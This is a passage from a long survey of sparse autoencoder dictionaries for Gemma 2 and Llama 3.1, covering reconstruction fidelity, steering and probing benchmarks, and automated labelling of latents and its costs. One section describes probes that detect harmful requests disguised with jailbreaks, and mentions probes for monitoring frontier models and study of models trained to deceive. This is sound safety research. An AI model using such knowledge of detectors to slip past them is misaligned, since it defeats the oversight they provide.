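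The 2B dictionary's reconstructions are on average 8% shorter than the real activations, as expected when a reconstruction misses part of each vector. This is not the shrinkage that L1 training causes. Neuronpedia's separate measure of that bias is 1.00, meaning that no uniform rescaling would improve the reconstructions.

Fidelity also depended on the text. Among the datasets Lieberum and colleagues tested, it was highest on formulaic mathematics problems and lowest on Europarl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the dictionaries were trained mostly on English text. Reconstruction error was close to zero for the first few tokens of a text and then rose quickly. At the attention sites it levelled off after about 100 tokens, while at the MLP sites it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly.

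The evaluations splice in one dictionary at a time. Circuit analysis, the main reason for covering every layer, may need several at once, and their errors could then add up. The team found that running the dictionaries and the model at lower numerical precision, which saves memory when several dictionaries are loaded, made almost no difference to the loss.

### The effect of width

The dictionaries at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model come in a series of widths, each twice the last. At the same L0, wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better. Most of their latents also activated less often, as expected if they had become more specific. But Lieberum and colleagues did not take this as proof that wider is better, because some of the extra latents might come from feature splitting. They released the series partly so that others could study this question.

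At every width, a small group of latents still activated very often. In an earlier comparison at three layers of the 9B model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of latents activated on more than a tenth of tokens, which is fewer than 80 latents in a dictionary of 131,072. But 80 such latents would supply at least eight of the active latents on an average token, a large share when the L0 is 50. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the successor suite added a penalty to prevent them.

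### Ratings of interpretability

The evidence that people can make sense of the latents also comes from that earlier comparison of JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, an older DeepMind design. Five people each rated one latent from each of 81 dictionaries, for 405 ratings in all. They saw examples from the full range of a latent's activations, not only the strongest, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it mostly had a single meaning. The three designs got similar ratings.

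In the automated version, Gemini Flash, a small Google model, described 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries and predicted their activations from the descriptions. The designs again differed little, and all did much better than an untrained SAE with random weights. The test is rather weak because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions, so the scores don't show whether a description holds for new text. The control also differs from that of Heap and colleagues, who later randomised the language model instead of the SAE.

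Neither test covered the 2B model or any width other than 131,072. The tests show that JumpReLU improved reconstruction without making latents less interpretable, but they do not show how interpretable a typical Gemma Scope latent is.

### Transcoders

The release also includes transcoders for every MLP of the 2B model, each with 16,384 latents. At equal sparsity, they raised the loss more than SAEs for the same MLPs did. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues suggested several explanations, including that transcoders work less well on Gemma's more complicated MLPs, that JumpReLU helps SAEs more, and that one of the two teams had made a mistake, but they did not determine the cause. Transcoders can still be the better choice for tracing circuits.

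### From the base model to the chat model

Nearly all the dictionaries were trained on base models, which have only learned to predict text, whereas most people use instruction-tuned models. Training a new set of dictionaries after each round of fine-tuning would take far more compute. Earlier work on other models had found that dictionaries for a base model often work on its chat version, and Lieberum and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B.

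The Gemma Scope team had the instruction-tuned model write 1,024 responses to prompts from the data Google had used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra. They then replaced its residual-stream activations with reconstructions from two kinds of dictionary, one trained on the base model and one on the instruction-tuned model. Both kinds raised the loss only a little, the base dictionaries slightly more. The base dictionaries explained noticeably less of the variance, but still did reasonably well. The 2B base dictionaries also did well on variance explained when applied to the instruction-tuned 2B model.

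The researchers suggested that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already has. It may also add chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token, and a dictionary that missed them would explain less variance without raising the loss much. This is plausible, but the experiment did not look for such features. Safety researchers may care about them even if they barely affect the average loss, for example if one is active only when the model refuses a request.

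The comparison may also make the base dictionaries look better than they are, because the dictionaries for the instruction-tuned model were trained on pretraining documents with chat markers around them, not on real conversations. A dictionary trained on conversations might have beaten the base dictionaries by a wider margin at reconstructing the responses.

When loss was measured on the users' prompts rather than the model's responses, replacing the activations sometimes lowered it. The team attributed this to fine-tuning, which doesn't train a model to predict what users will write, so its predictions there are already poor. Loss on prompts is therefore a bad test of a dictionary for a chat model.

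Later researchers looked directly for the differences between the base and fine-tuned models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) work with crosscoders in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. A crosscoder learns one shared dictionary for both models, so researchers can follow how a concept changes between them.

### The viewer and later studies

Neuronpedia built a public viewer for the release. On its page *gemma-2-2b*, visitors can search for latents by description, or enter text and see which latents it activates. Google DeepMind's announcement shows a latent for idioms, which activates on "socks" in "knock their socks off" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". Many descriptions are much less helpful. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini's description of one latent from layer 2 of the 2B model is "concepts related to evaluation and assessment", which gives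 readers a place to start but little idea of which words will activate the latent.

Other researchers used the weights for experiments that they could not have run on the dictionaries for Sonnet or GPT-4. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* uses dictionaries for layer 20 of the 9B model to study the variance that they leave unexplained. For a dictionary with W latents, the unexplained share fit

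unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

The unexplained share is 31% with 16,384 latents and 22% with a million. If the trend continues, no dictionary of this kind will get below about 19%, which is similar to the floor that Gao and colleagues had fitted for GPT-4. Adding a linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction left about 12% unexplained. A floor like this can't consist only of what Olah meant by "dark matter", rare features that a larger dictionary would eventually find.

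Zaher and colleagues also needed dictionaries at every layer to show that the benefit of width changes from one layer to the next.

Open weights also let researchers check each other's measurements. Karvonen and colleagues ran their benchmark on Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 to 1 million latents and published the scores. Chanin later repeated the tests on the 16,384-latent dictionary for layer 12 of the 2B model. All but one score matched to within 0.012. The exception differed by 0.042, which was within the noise of repeated runs.

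Researchers have since often tested new designs on layer 12 of the 2B model. Karvonen and colleagues trained most of their own SAEs there, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) still uses that layer and also reports results for Gemma Scope's dictionaries. A shared test layer makes results easier to compare, but researchers now know much more about one layer of a small model than about the others Google DeepMind trained dictionaries for.

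The DeepMind team ended its paper with a list of open problems, including whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts. It also asked whether SAEs could help with real tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, "compared to fair baselines". Casper had asked something similar of Anthropic two months earlier.

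## How Gemma Scope dictionaries performed on practical tasks

Researchers soon answered the Gemma Scope team's question about real tasks, because anyone could download the dictionaries and test them against methods that need less compute. Most of the results were unfavourable, but they need careful reading because the dictionaries are trained without any information about how people will use them, while the competing prompts and classifiers are built for the task. That difference doesn't matter to someone with a task to do. If a classifier detects harmful requests better than a latent does, they should use the classifier. The difference matters much more to someone who wants to know whether the latents match concepts inside the model, or who doesn't yet know what to look for.

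### AxBench: steering and detecting 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford (2025) compared 15 methods on two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. Methods that learn from examples trained on 144 passages per concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the Gemma model under test wrote the other half. The evaluation passages included harder cases, such as passages that used a related word in a different sense.

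For detection, each method had to tell passages with the concept from passages without it. The score is the probability that a method rates a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For steering, each method had to work the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. These are the averages over the four layers for some of the methods:

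| Method | What it needs | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A description of the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | Labelled examples | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | Labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | Labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching label | A Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
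| Latent that best separates the examples | Labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Labelled examples | 0.914 | – |

On detection, the latent with the matching label did badly, scoring 0.695. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever latent best separated the training passages, the score rose to 0.917, which closes nine tenths of the gap to the best method. The dictionary usually contained a good detector, but it was not the latent with the matching label. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that Neuronpedia's labels lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance.

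The 0.917 is not impressive in itself, because counting words, without using Gemma, scored 0.914. The training passages that contained the concept also had different authors from those that did not, so a method that learns from them may pick up GPT-4o mini's style along with the concept, which a latent given only a label cannot do.

The weak steering result is harder to explain by a poor choice of latent, because choosing the latent with labelled examples made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents, so a direction that is good for recognising a concept is evidently not always good for making the model write about it. Simple difference vectors steered better than the latents, the reverse of Anthropic's result on Sonnet, but Wu and colleagues built each vector from 72 positive and 72 negative examples, far more than Anthropic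 had used.

Prompting outperformed every other method, by a wide margin on the 9B model. It has an advantage because Google trained these models to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy one. Comparing a latent with prompting is therefore a poor test of whether the latent represents the bridge, but it is the right comparison for anyone who only wants the model to mention it.

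### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

One reply to AxBench was that researchers had been steering with the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that mainly track what the model reads from latents that mainly affect what it writes. They first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most promotes, by multiplying the direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into next-token scores. They then compute two numbers:

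- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that also appear in this list.
- The output score measures how likely one of the listed tokens becomes as the next word when the researchers turn the latent up strongly after a neutral opening, "In my experience,".

A latent in layer 8 of the 2B model activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Turning it up moderately had no effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 promotes the word "hair", and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. In samples of 100 latents per layer, high input scores were typical in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third,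 and few latents had both. Neuronpedia bases its descriptions on the text that activates a latent, so they are little help in judging whether the latent can steer the model.

Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench steering test on the 9B model and dropped latents with low output scores:

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
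| Latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it comes from the rerun. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain appeared before they filtered anything, which they attribute to a different sample of instructions or to instability in the judge. The filtered score also averages only the latents that passed the filter, while the other methods had to steer towards every concept. If the latent for a concept fails the filter, the user has no latent to steer with. The experiment shows that some latents steer well and that a test that takes little compute can identify them, but not that a dictionary can steer towards an arbitrary concept as well as fine-tuning can.

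Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attributed the poor steering results to the latents' labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that are active on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag. After discarding rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. At layers 17 and 32 of the 9B model, steering with the pairs from several forums worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Steering with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels worked about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found.

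Dropping the output score from the procedure made only a modest difference, so a good match between latent and label seems to be enough in many cases. This is good evidence that some latents affect the concept they detect, because the labels came from text and the test was on what the model wrote. But Jørgensen and Hansen call it a partial rebuttal. They tested only the best matches and used human labels to find them, which gives up the dictionary's main advantage of not needing labels. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for checking what a latent means than for production.

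Later work in 2026 still treats choosing which latents to steer as an unsolved problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it, and suggests adding related latents that feature splitting has separated. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how strongly each latent needs turning up from the dictionary's weights alone. The crowding of similar directions around a latent's direction partly predicted this, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. The correlation weakened in deep layers, where steering often needed more strength than their experiments allowed.

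### Probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of detection than AxBench's synthetic passages. It collects 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page, a name belongs to a basketball player, or a sentence is grammatical. Two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on Gemma Scope.

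The SAE probes used the 9B model's layer 20 activation on the last token of each text. For each task, the researchers ran the dictionary on the training examples, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those latents. The competing methods used the raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

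With several dictionaries and several numbers of latents to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the other methods on many tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used a procedure they called a "quiver of arrows", which imitates a practitioner who picks one method from a set for each task using validation data and only then measures it on test data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes in the set. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than when the set had no SAE probes.

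That was not surprising, since a simple classifier with plenty of clean data can find almost any signal present. The researchers expected latents to help when data were poor, because a short list of meaningful latents should leave less room for error. So they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

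The Gemma Scope dictionaries also did worse than plain logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", the best latent scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French text, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. Sonnet's hand-picked Golden Gate Bridge latent had worked much better in other languages. Using another language model to remove irrelevant latents recovered only a little of the lost performance.

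Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. In that study, each latent's input to the probe was its highest activation anywhere in the prompt, not just on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets:

| SAE probes | Competing methods | Datasets on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
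| Highest activation in the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

Most of the dictionaries' apparent advantage disappeared once the competing probes could also use the whole text. Anthropic had given its ordinary probes the highest value of each activation coordinate across the text, which is a poor baseline because a single coordinate means little by itself.

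The study shows that latents do not make better classifiers on these tasks, but it is weaker evidence about whether they correspond to anything in the model. An SAE probe starts at a disadvantage because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. Kantamneni and colleagues also thought that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a classifier only mildly.

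### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They chose it because people care about it for its own sake and can describe it without mentioning interpretability. They hypothesized that a probe on a few latents would rely on the main concepts involved, and so handle unfamiliar data better than a probe on the full activation, which has more room to learn accidental patterns.

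The training set had 4,046 prompts, some disguised with one of four jailbreaks. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two jailbreaks not in the training set. It also included prompts that looked harmful but were not, such as a request only to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

A linear probe on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned 9B model scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data, on the same scale as AxBench's detection scores. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted it and generalised to new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, contrary to the team's prediction.

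The dictionaries may have done worse because their training data lacked real conversations, but training further versions on such conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructions scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones than probes trained on the real activations, so the reconstructions leave out some information that is useful to the probes.

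The team announced in 2025 that it would give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. It planned instead to study differences between versions of a model, models that researchers have trained to deceive, and reasoning models. Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing result alone would not have changed the team's direction. They also cited the negative results on steering, probing and unlearning (removing a model's knowledge of a subject), the known defects of latents such as feature absorption, and the shortage of convincing successes. They speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, though they did not think them useless. They recommended linear probes for monitoring frontier models now, because the probes take little compute and work well enough.

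Samuel Marks, whose team had traced circuits through latents in smaller models, objected that the experiment did not test SAEs as such, because even a perfect dictionary might not yield sparse probes that generalise better. In his view, the failed hypothesis was that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classification in general. A fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by deleting those that respond to an irrelevant cue.

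A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is something people want to find. They would have accepted results slightly worse than the linear probe's, but thought a large gap meant that the dictionary lacked the right concept or that the model has no such concept. Another commenter thought the model might well have its own concept of harmful intent, close but not identical to the benchmark's. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels would then score higher even if the latent described the model more accurately. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

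### Finding concepts that nobody has specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute the negative results mainly to the kind of task tested. In steering and probing, the researcher names a concept at the start, and there are many good ways to act on a named concept. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are better suited to finding concepts the researcher can't name in advance, such as those that predict whether people will click on a news headline. A dictionary provides a list of candidates to test against the clicks.

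The probing studies provide some support for this. While building its test, the DeepMind team noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so the team corrected this and other formatting differences. The corrections also helped the linear probe, which would otherwise have learned the same accidental cues, so the final comparison somewhat understates the dictionary's contribution.

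Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but its activations often didn't match the labels, and many of the sentences where they differed did look ungrammatical. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of the labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the original labels.

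In both studies, though, a simpler method could find similar things. Logistic regression also identified mislabeled sentences. Reading the passages in a large body of text that most activated an ordinary probe revealed another accidental cue, that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop. The dictionary still has practical advantages, because it separates several patterns where a probe gives only one, and Neuronpedia already has descriptions of the latents. But dictionaries should be compared with fair baselines for discovery as well as for detection. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, one team member thought it was still unclear whether SAEs generate hypotheses better than methods that need no access to a model's internals.

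### Whether the standard measures predict usefulness

Researchers had mostly improved dictionaries by lowering reconstruction error at a given sparsity. If that also made dictionaries more useful, the disappointing results might only reflect immature designs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by comparing eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they concluded that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

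In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues also found that better reconstruction did not always mean better results on other tests. ReLU dictionaries were the worst at preserving the model's predictions, yet wide ones with more than 200 active latents were the best when a probe could use only one latent. Widening dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores but worsened feature absorption in nearly every design.

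Most designs also did worse at larger widths on a test of how well they separate concepts. The test starts with a classifier that has learned to use a person's gender as a cue to their profession, then removes the 20 latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much better the classifier identifies professions. The Matryoshka design was the exception and generally improved with width. Chanin's later checks cast doubt on this kind of test, so the evidence from absorption is more reliable.

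In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a dictionary can score well without learning its directions. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

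They then trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with versions in which they restricted what training could change:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent stay random.

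The scores for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B were:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Changing one fact and leaving related ones alone (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 at an L0 of 160 |

The second measure tests, for example, whether swapping latents can change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. When a probe could use only one latent, even the frozen-decoder dictionary matched the fully trained one in some settings, at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by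 chance.

The close matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than its name implies. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any other direction, so the dictionary can still learn a lot in training. The fully frozen versions fell much further behind on reconstruction and on changing facts, and only about 30% of the frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. These results show that several standard scores barely depend on how far the directions have moved from random ones, which is a serious flaw. They do not show that Gemma Scope's own latents are no better than random, since Korznikov and colleagues trained their own dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues describe their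 work as a critique of evaluation methods, not of SAEs as a whole.

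## Llama Scope and other open dictionaries for Llama models

Most of these tests used Gemma 2, because Google DeepMind had already published dictionaries for it. Between mid-2024 and early 2025, three other groups published dictionaries for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai trained dictionaries for every layer of one model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained dictionaries for a few layers and wrote software that can describe millions of latents. Goodfire, a start-up in San Francisco, built a steering product on its dictionaries.

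### Llama Scope

*Llama Scope* appeared in October 2024, three months after Gemma Scope, and has much the same purpose of letting other researchers trace circuits without training their own dictionaries. Fudan's OpenMOSS team and its partners trained the dictionaries and released the weights.

Llama Scope covers the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Each layer has dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP, plus a transcoder for the MLP. Each comes in two widths, 32,768 and 131,072 latents, which are 8 and 32 times the length of the activation vector. In total there are 256 dictionaries with about 21 million latents.

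### Three changes to TopK

The team started from TopK, the rule OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and changed it in three ways.

The first change is that Llama Scope picks the top k latents by pre-activation times the length of the decoder direction, where ordinary TopK uses pre-activation alone. The product is the length of the vector a latent would add to the reconstruction, so ranking by pre-activation alone makes sense only if all the directions are equally long. Suppose one latent has a pre-activation of 3 and a direction of length 0.5, and another has a pre-activation of 2 and a direction of length 1. The first would add a vector of length 1.5 and the second a vector of length 2. With k = 1, ordinary TopK keeps the first latent and Llama Scope keeps the second. Under the modified rule, training can let each direction take whatever length gives the lowest error.

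The team also lowers k during training. Starting with a larger k gives more latents some training before fewer can be active at once, so this change addresses dead latents, as OpenAI's auxiliary loss does.

The third change comes after training, when the team replaces the TopK rule with JumpReLU, using a single threshold for the whole dictionary. This removes TopK's fixed limit on the number of active latents per token. Whether a latent is active also no longer depends on how it ranks against the others, so it can be computed alone, which is convenient for following a few latents through a model. A single threshold is simpler than learning one for each latent, as Gemma Scope does, but it can't be set higher for noisy latents than for clean ones.

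It is hard to tell how much each change helped. The team compared versions of the recipe with and without particular changes (ablations), but it suspected a bug in its plain TopK baseline. If the baseline was worse than it should have been, the improvements over it look larger than they are.

The comparison with older ReLU dictionaries does not have this problem. Those had about 150 active latents on an average token, and Llama Scope's have about 50, so a person studying what the model represents at a token has about a third as many to read. But 50 may not be closer to the number of features Llama uses, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that many common dictionaries allow too few active latents.

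### Longer texts, the chat model and the effect of width

The Fudan team also tested its dictionaries on passages of 8,192 tokens, eight times the length of the training passages. This was worth checking because OpenAI had found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct. The team then applied the dictionaries, trained only on the base model, to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. It reported that they generalised in both cases, which agrees with what Lieberum and colleagues had found on Gemma 2 9B. As in their test, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionaries cover features peculiar to chat.

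To study the effect of width, the team compared latent directions in the two sizes of dictionary. Latents that come from feature splitting should lie close to a latent in the smaller dictionary, as the San Francisco latents did in Sonnet. The team concluded that the wider dictionaries also find new features, such as one about Brexit. Anthropic had seen something similar with its earthquake latents.

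Cosine similarity is an imperfect test of whether a latent is new. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports that some latents in larger dictionaries combine several latents from a smaller one. A latent that combines four perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each, so it may be mistaken for a new one.

### A version for a reasoning model

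In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, along with smaller models trained to imitate R1. One of these was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. According to Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B*, the OpenMOSS team released dictionaries for this model in February 2025.

The team trained them on three datasets of 800 million tokens each. One contains only text from SlimPajama, a public collection of general text. Another contains only text from OpenR1-Math, a set of mathematics problems with worked reasoning, and the third is half of each. The dictionaries trained on the third dataset, listed on Neuronpedia as *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K*, each have 32,768 latents and use JumpReLU. GPT-4o mini described one latent in a dictionary trained only on mathematics as "mathematical expressions or calculations involving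 variables and constants".

The three versions share the same base model and fine-tuning and differ only in the text used to train the dictionary. They could be used to investigate whether a concept gets a latent because it is common in the dictionary's training text or in the model's, a question Anthropic had to leave open on Sonnet. But the model card for OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* contains only a licence line, with no measurements of how well any version reconstructs the model's activations.

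### EleutherAI's dictionaries

EleutherAI covered far fewer layers of Llama 3.1 8B but used wider dictionaries. Its *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* set covers only layers 23 and 29, with one dictionary for the residual stream and one for the MLP output at each layer. Each dictionary has 262,144 latents, 64 for each dimension of the residual stream. EleutherAI trained them on about 8.5 billion tokens of RedPajama v2, a public collection of web text, using the version of the TopK loss that OpenAI designed to keep a dictionary usable at several values of k.

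EleutherAI's training library computes activations during training and stores none of them, as documented in PyPI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*. People without large storage systems can therefore train dictionaries on big models, but they have to run the model again for every new setting they try. Google DeepMind instead stored 20 pebibytes of activations because it wanted to train many dictionaries on the same ones.

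EleutherAI also published an earlier set for Llama 3 8B, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, before all of its dictionaries had finished training. The layer 24 dictionary was complete, but the others were early checkpoints that the group planned to replace as the run continued.

### What it costs to describe a million latents

EleutherAI's larger contribution was a pipeline for describing latents. It released a first version in July 2024, and Paulo and colleagues later presented the pipeline in full. At the first release, EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

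The full version runs the model and dictionary over 10 million tokens and records when each latent is active. Llama 3.1 70B then reads passages that activate a latent, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and writes a short description. In a test on more than 500 latents, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 for Llama's descriptions, 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 0.75 for a person's, though the person described only 100 of the latents. By this measure, having Claude or a person write the descriptions instead would not have helped much.

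Besides detection and fuzzing, Paulo and colleagues introduced two more alternatives to simulation, the older method of predicting every activation. Both treat a description as a way of telling activating passages from others:

- In surprisal scoring, a model predicts a passage's text with the description in front of it, and again with a placeholder. A good description should help more on passages that activate the latent.
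- In embedding scoring, a small model turns the description and the passages into vectors. The vectors of activating passages should lie closer to the description's.

The costs below assume 100 passages per latent and Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, except for embedding scoring, which uses a model with 400 million parameters. The last column is the rank correlation with human ratings of 81 descriptions:

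| Scoring method | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing scores agreed with human judgments better than simulation scores did, at a fifth of the cost or less. Writing descriptions costs about $200 per million latents, while scoring them by fuzzing at these settings costs about $6,800. For all 21 million latents in Llama Scope, the descriptions would cost roughly $4,200 and the fuzzing scores $140,000. A smaller budget would require scoring only a sample, or using fewer passages and accepting more noise.

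### What the scores showed

Paulo and colleagues scored their Llama dictionaries alongside Gemma Scope's, and compared both with neurons. For the neurons they counted only the 32 most active ones on each token, which makes them as sparse as latents and easier to describe. These are median scores, where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve:

| Descriptions of | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, Llama 3.1 8B residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
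| Latents, Llama 3.1 8B MLP output | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Latents, Gemma 2 9B residual stream, width 131,072 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Latents of an untrained dictionary | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Any latent, with a random description | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Llama's neurons did no better than the latents of an untrained dictionary. Trained latents did much better than both, which supports what Anthropic had found on Sonnet with much smaller samples. The gap between the Llama and Gemma dictionaries is less informative, because they differ in width, design and training text as well as in the model.

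The untrained dictionary is also a fairly easy control to beat, as Heap and colleagues' later results with randomised language models showed. The passages that do not activate the latent are random, so they are usually unrelated to its topic, and a description that is too broad can still score well.

The scoring methods can also give the same latent very different scores. A latent for web addresses that contain a query scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the judge only had to tell marked web addresses from other marked text, whereas in simulation it had to work out which part of each address would activate the latent. A latent for verbs such as "is" in "this is technically correct" scored 0.9 on fuzzing because its description fitted the marked words. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because the description gave so little information about the kind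 of passage. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method.

In the first version of the pipeline, EleutherAI tried a stricter test on GPT-2, asking a model to write new sentences that should activate a latent according to its description. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, none of the sentences activated the latent. The group could not tell whether the descriptions lacked necessary detail or the model was bad at the task.

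Paulo and colleagues also found that counts of dead latents depend heavily on the text. In the wider Gemma Scope dictionaries, 15% of latents never activated over 10 million tokens of RedPajama cut into 256-token passages. The share was 5% with 1,024-token passages, the length used in training, and 1% with short passages from a collection closer to the training text. The dead-latent figures for Sonnet and GPT-4 come from each company's own text, so the text may account for part of the difference between them.

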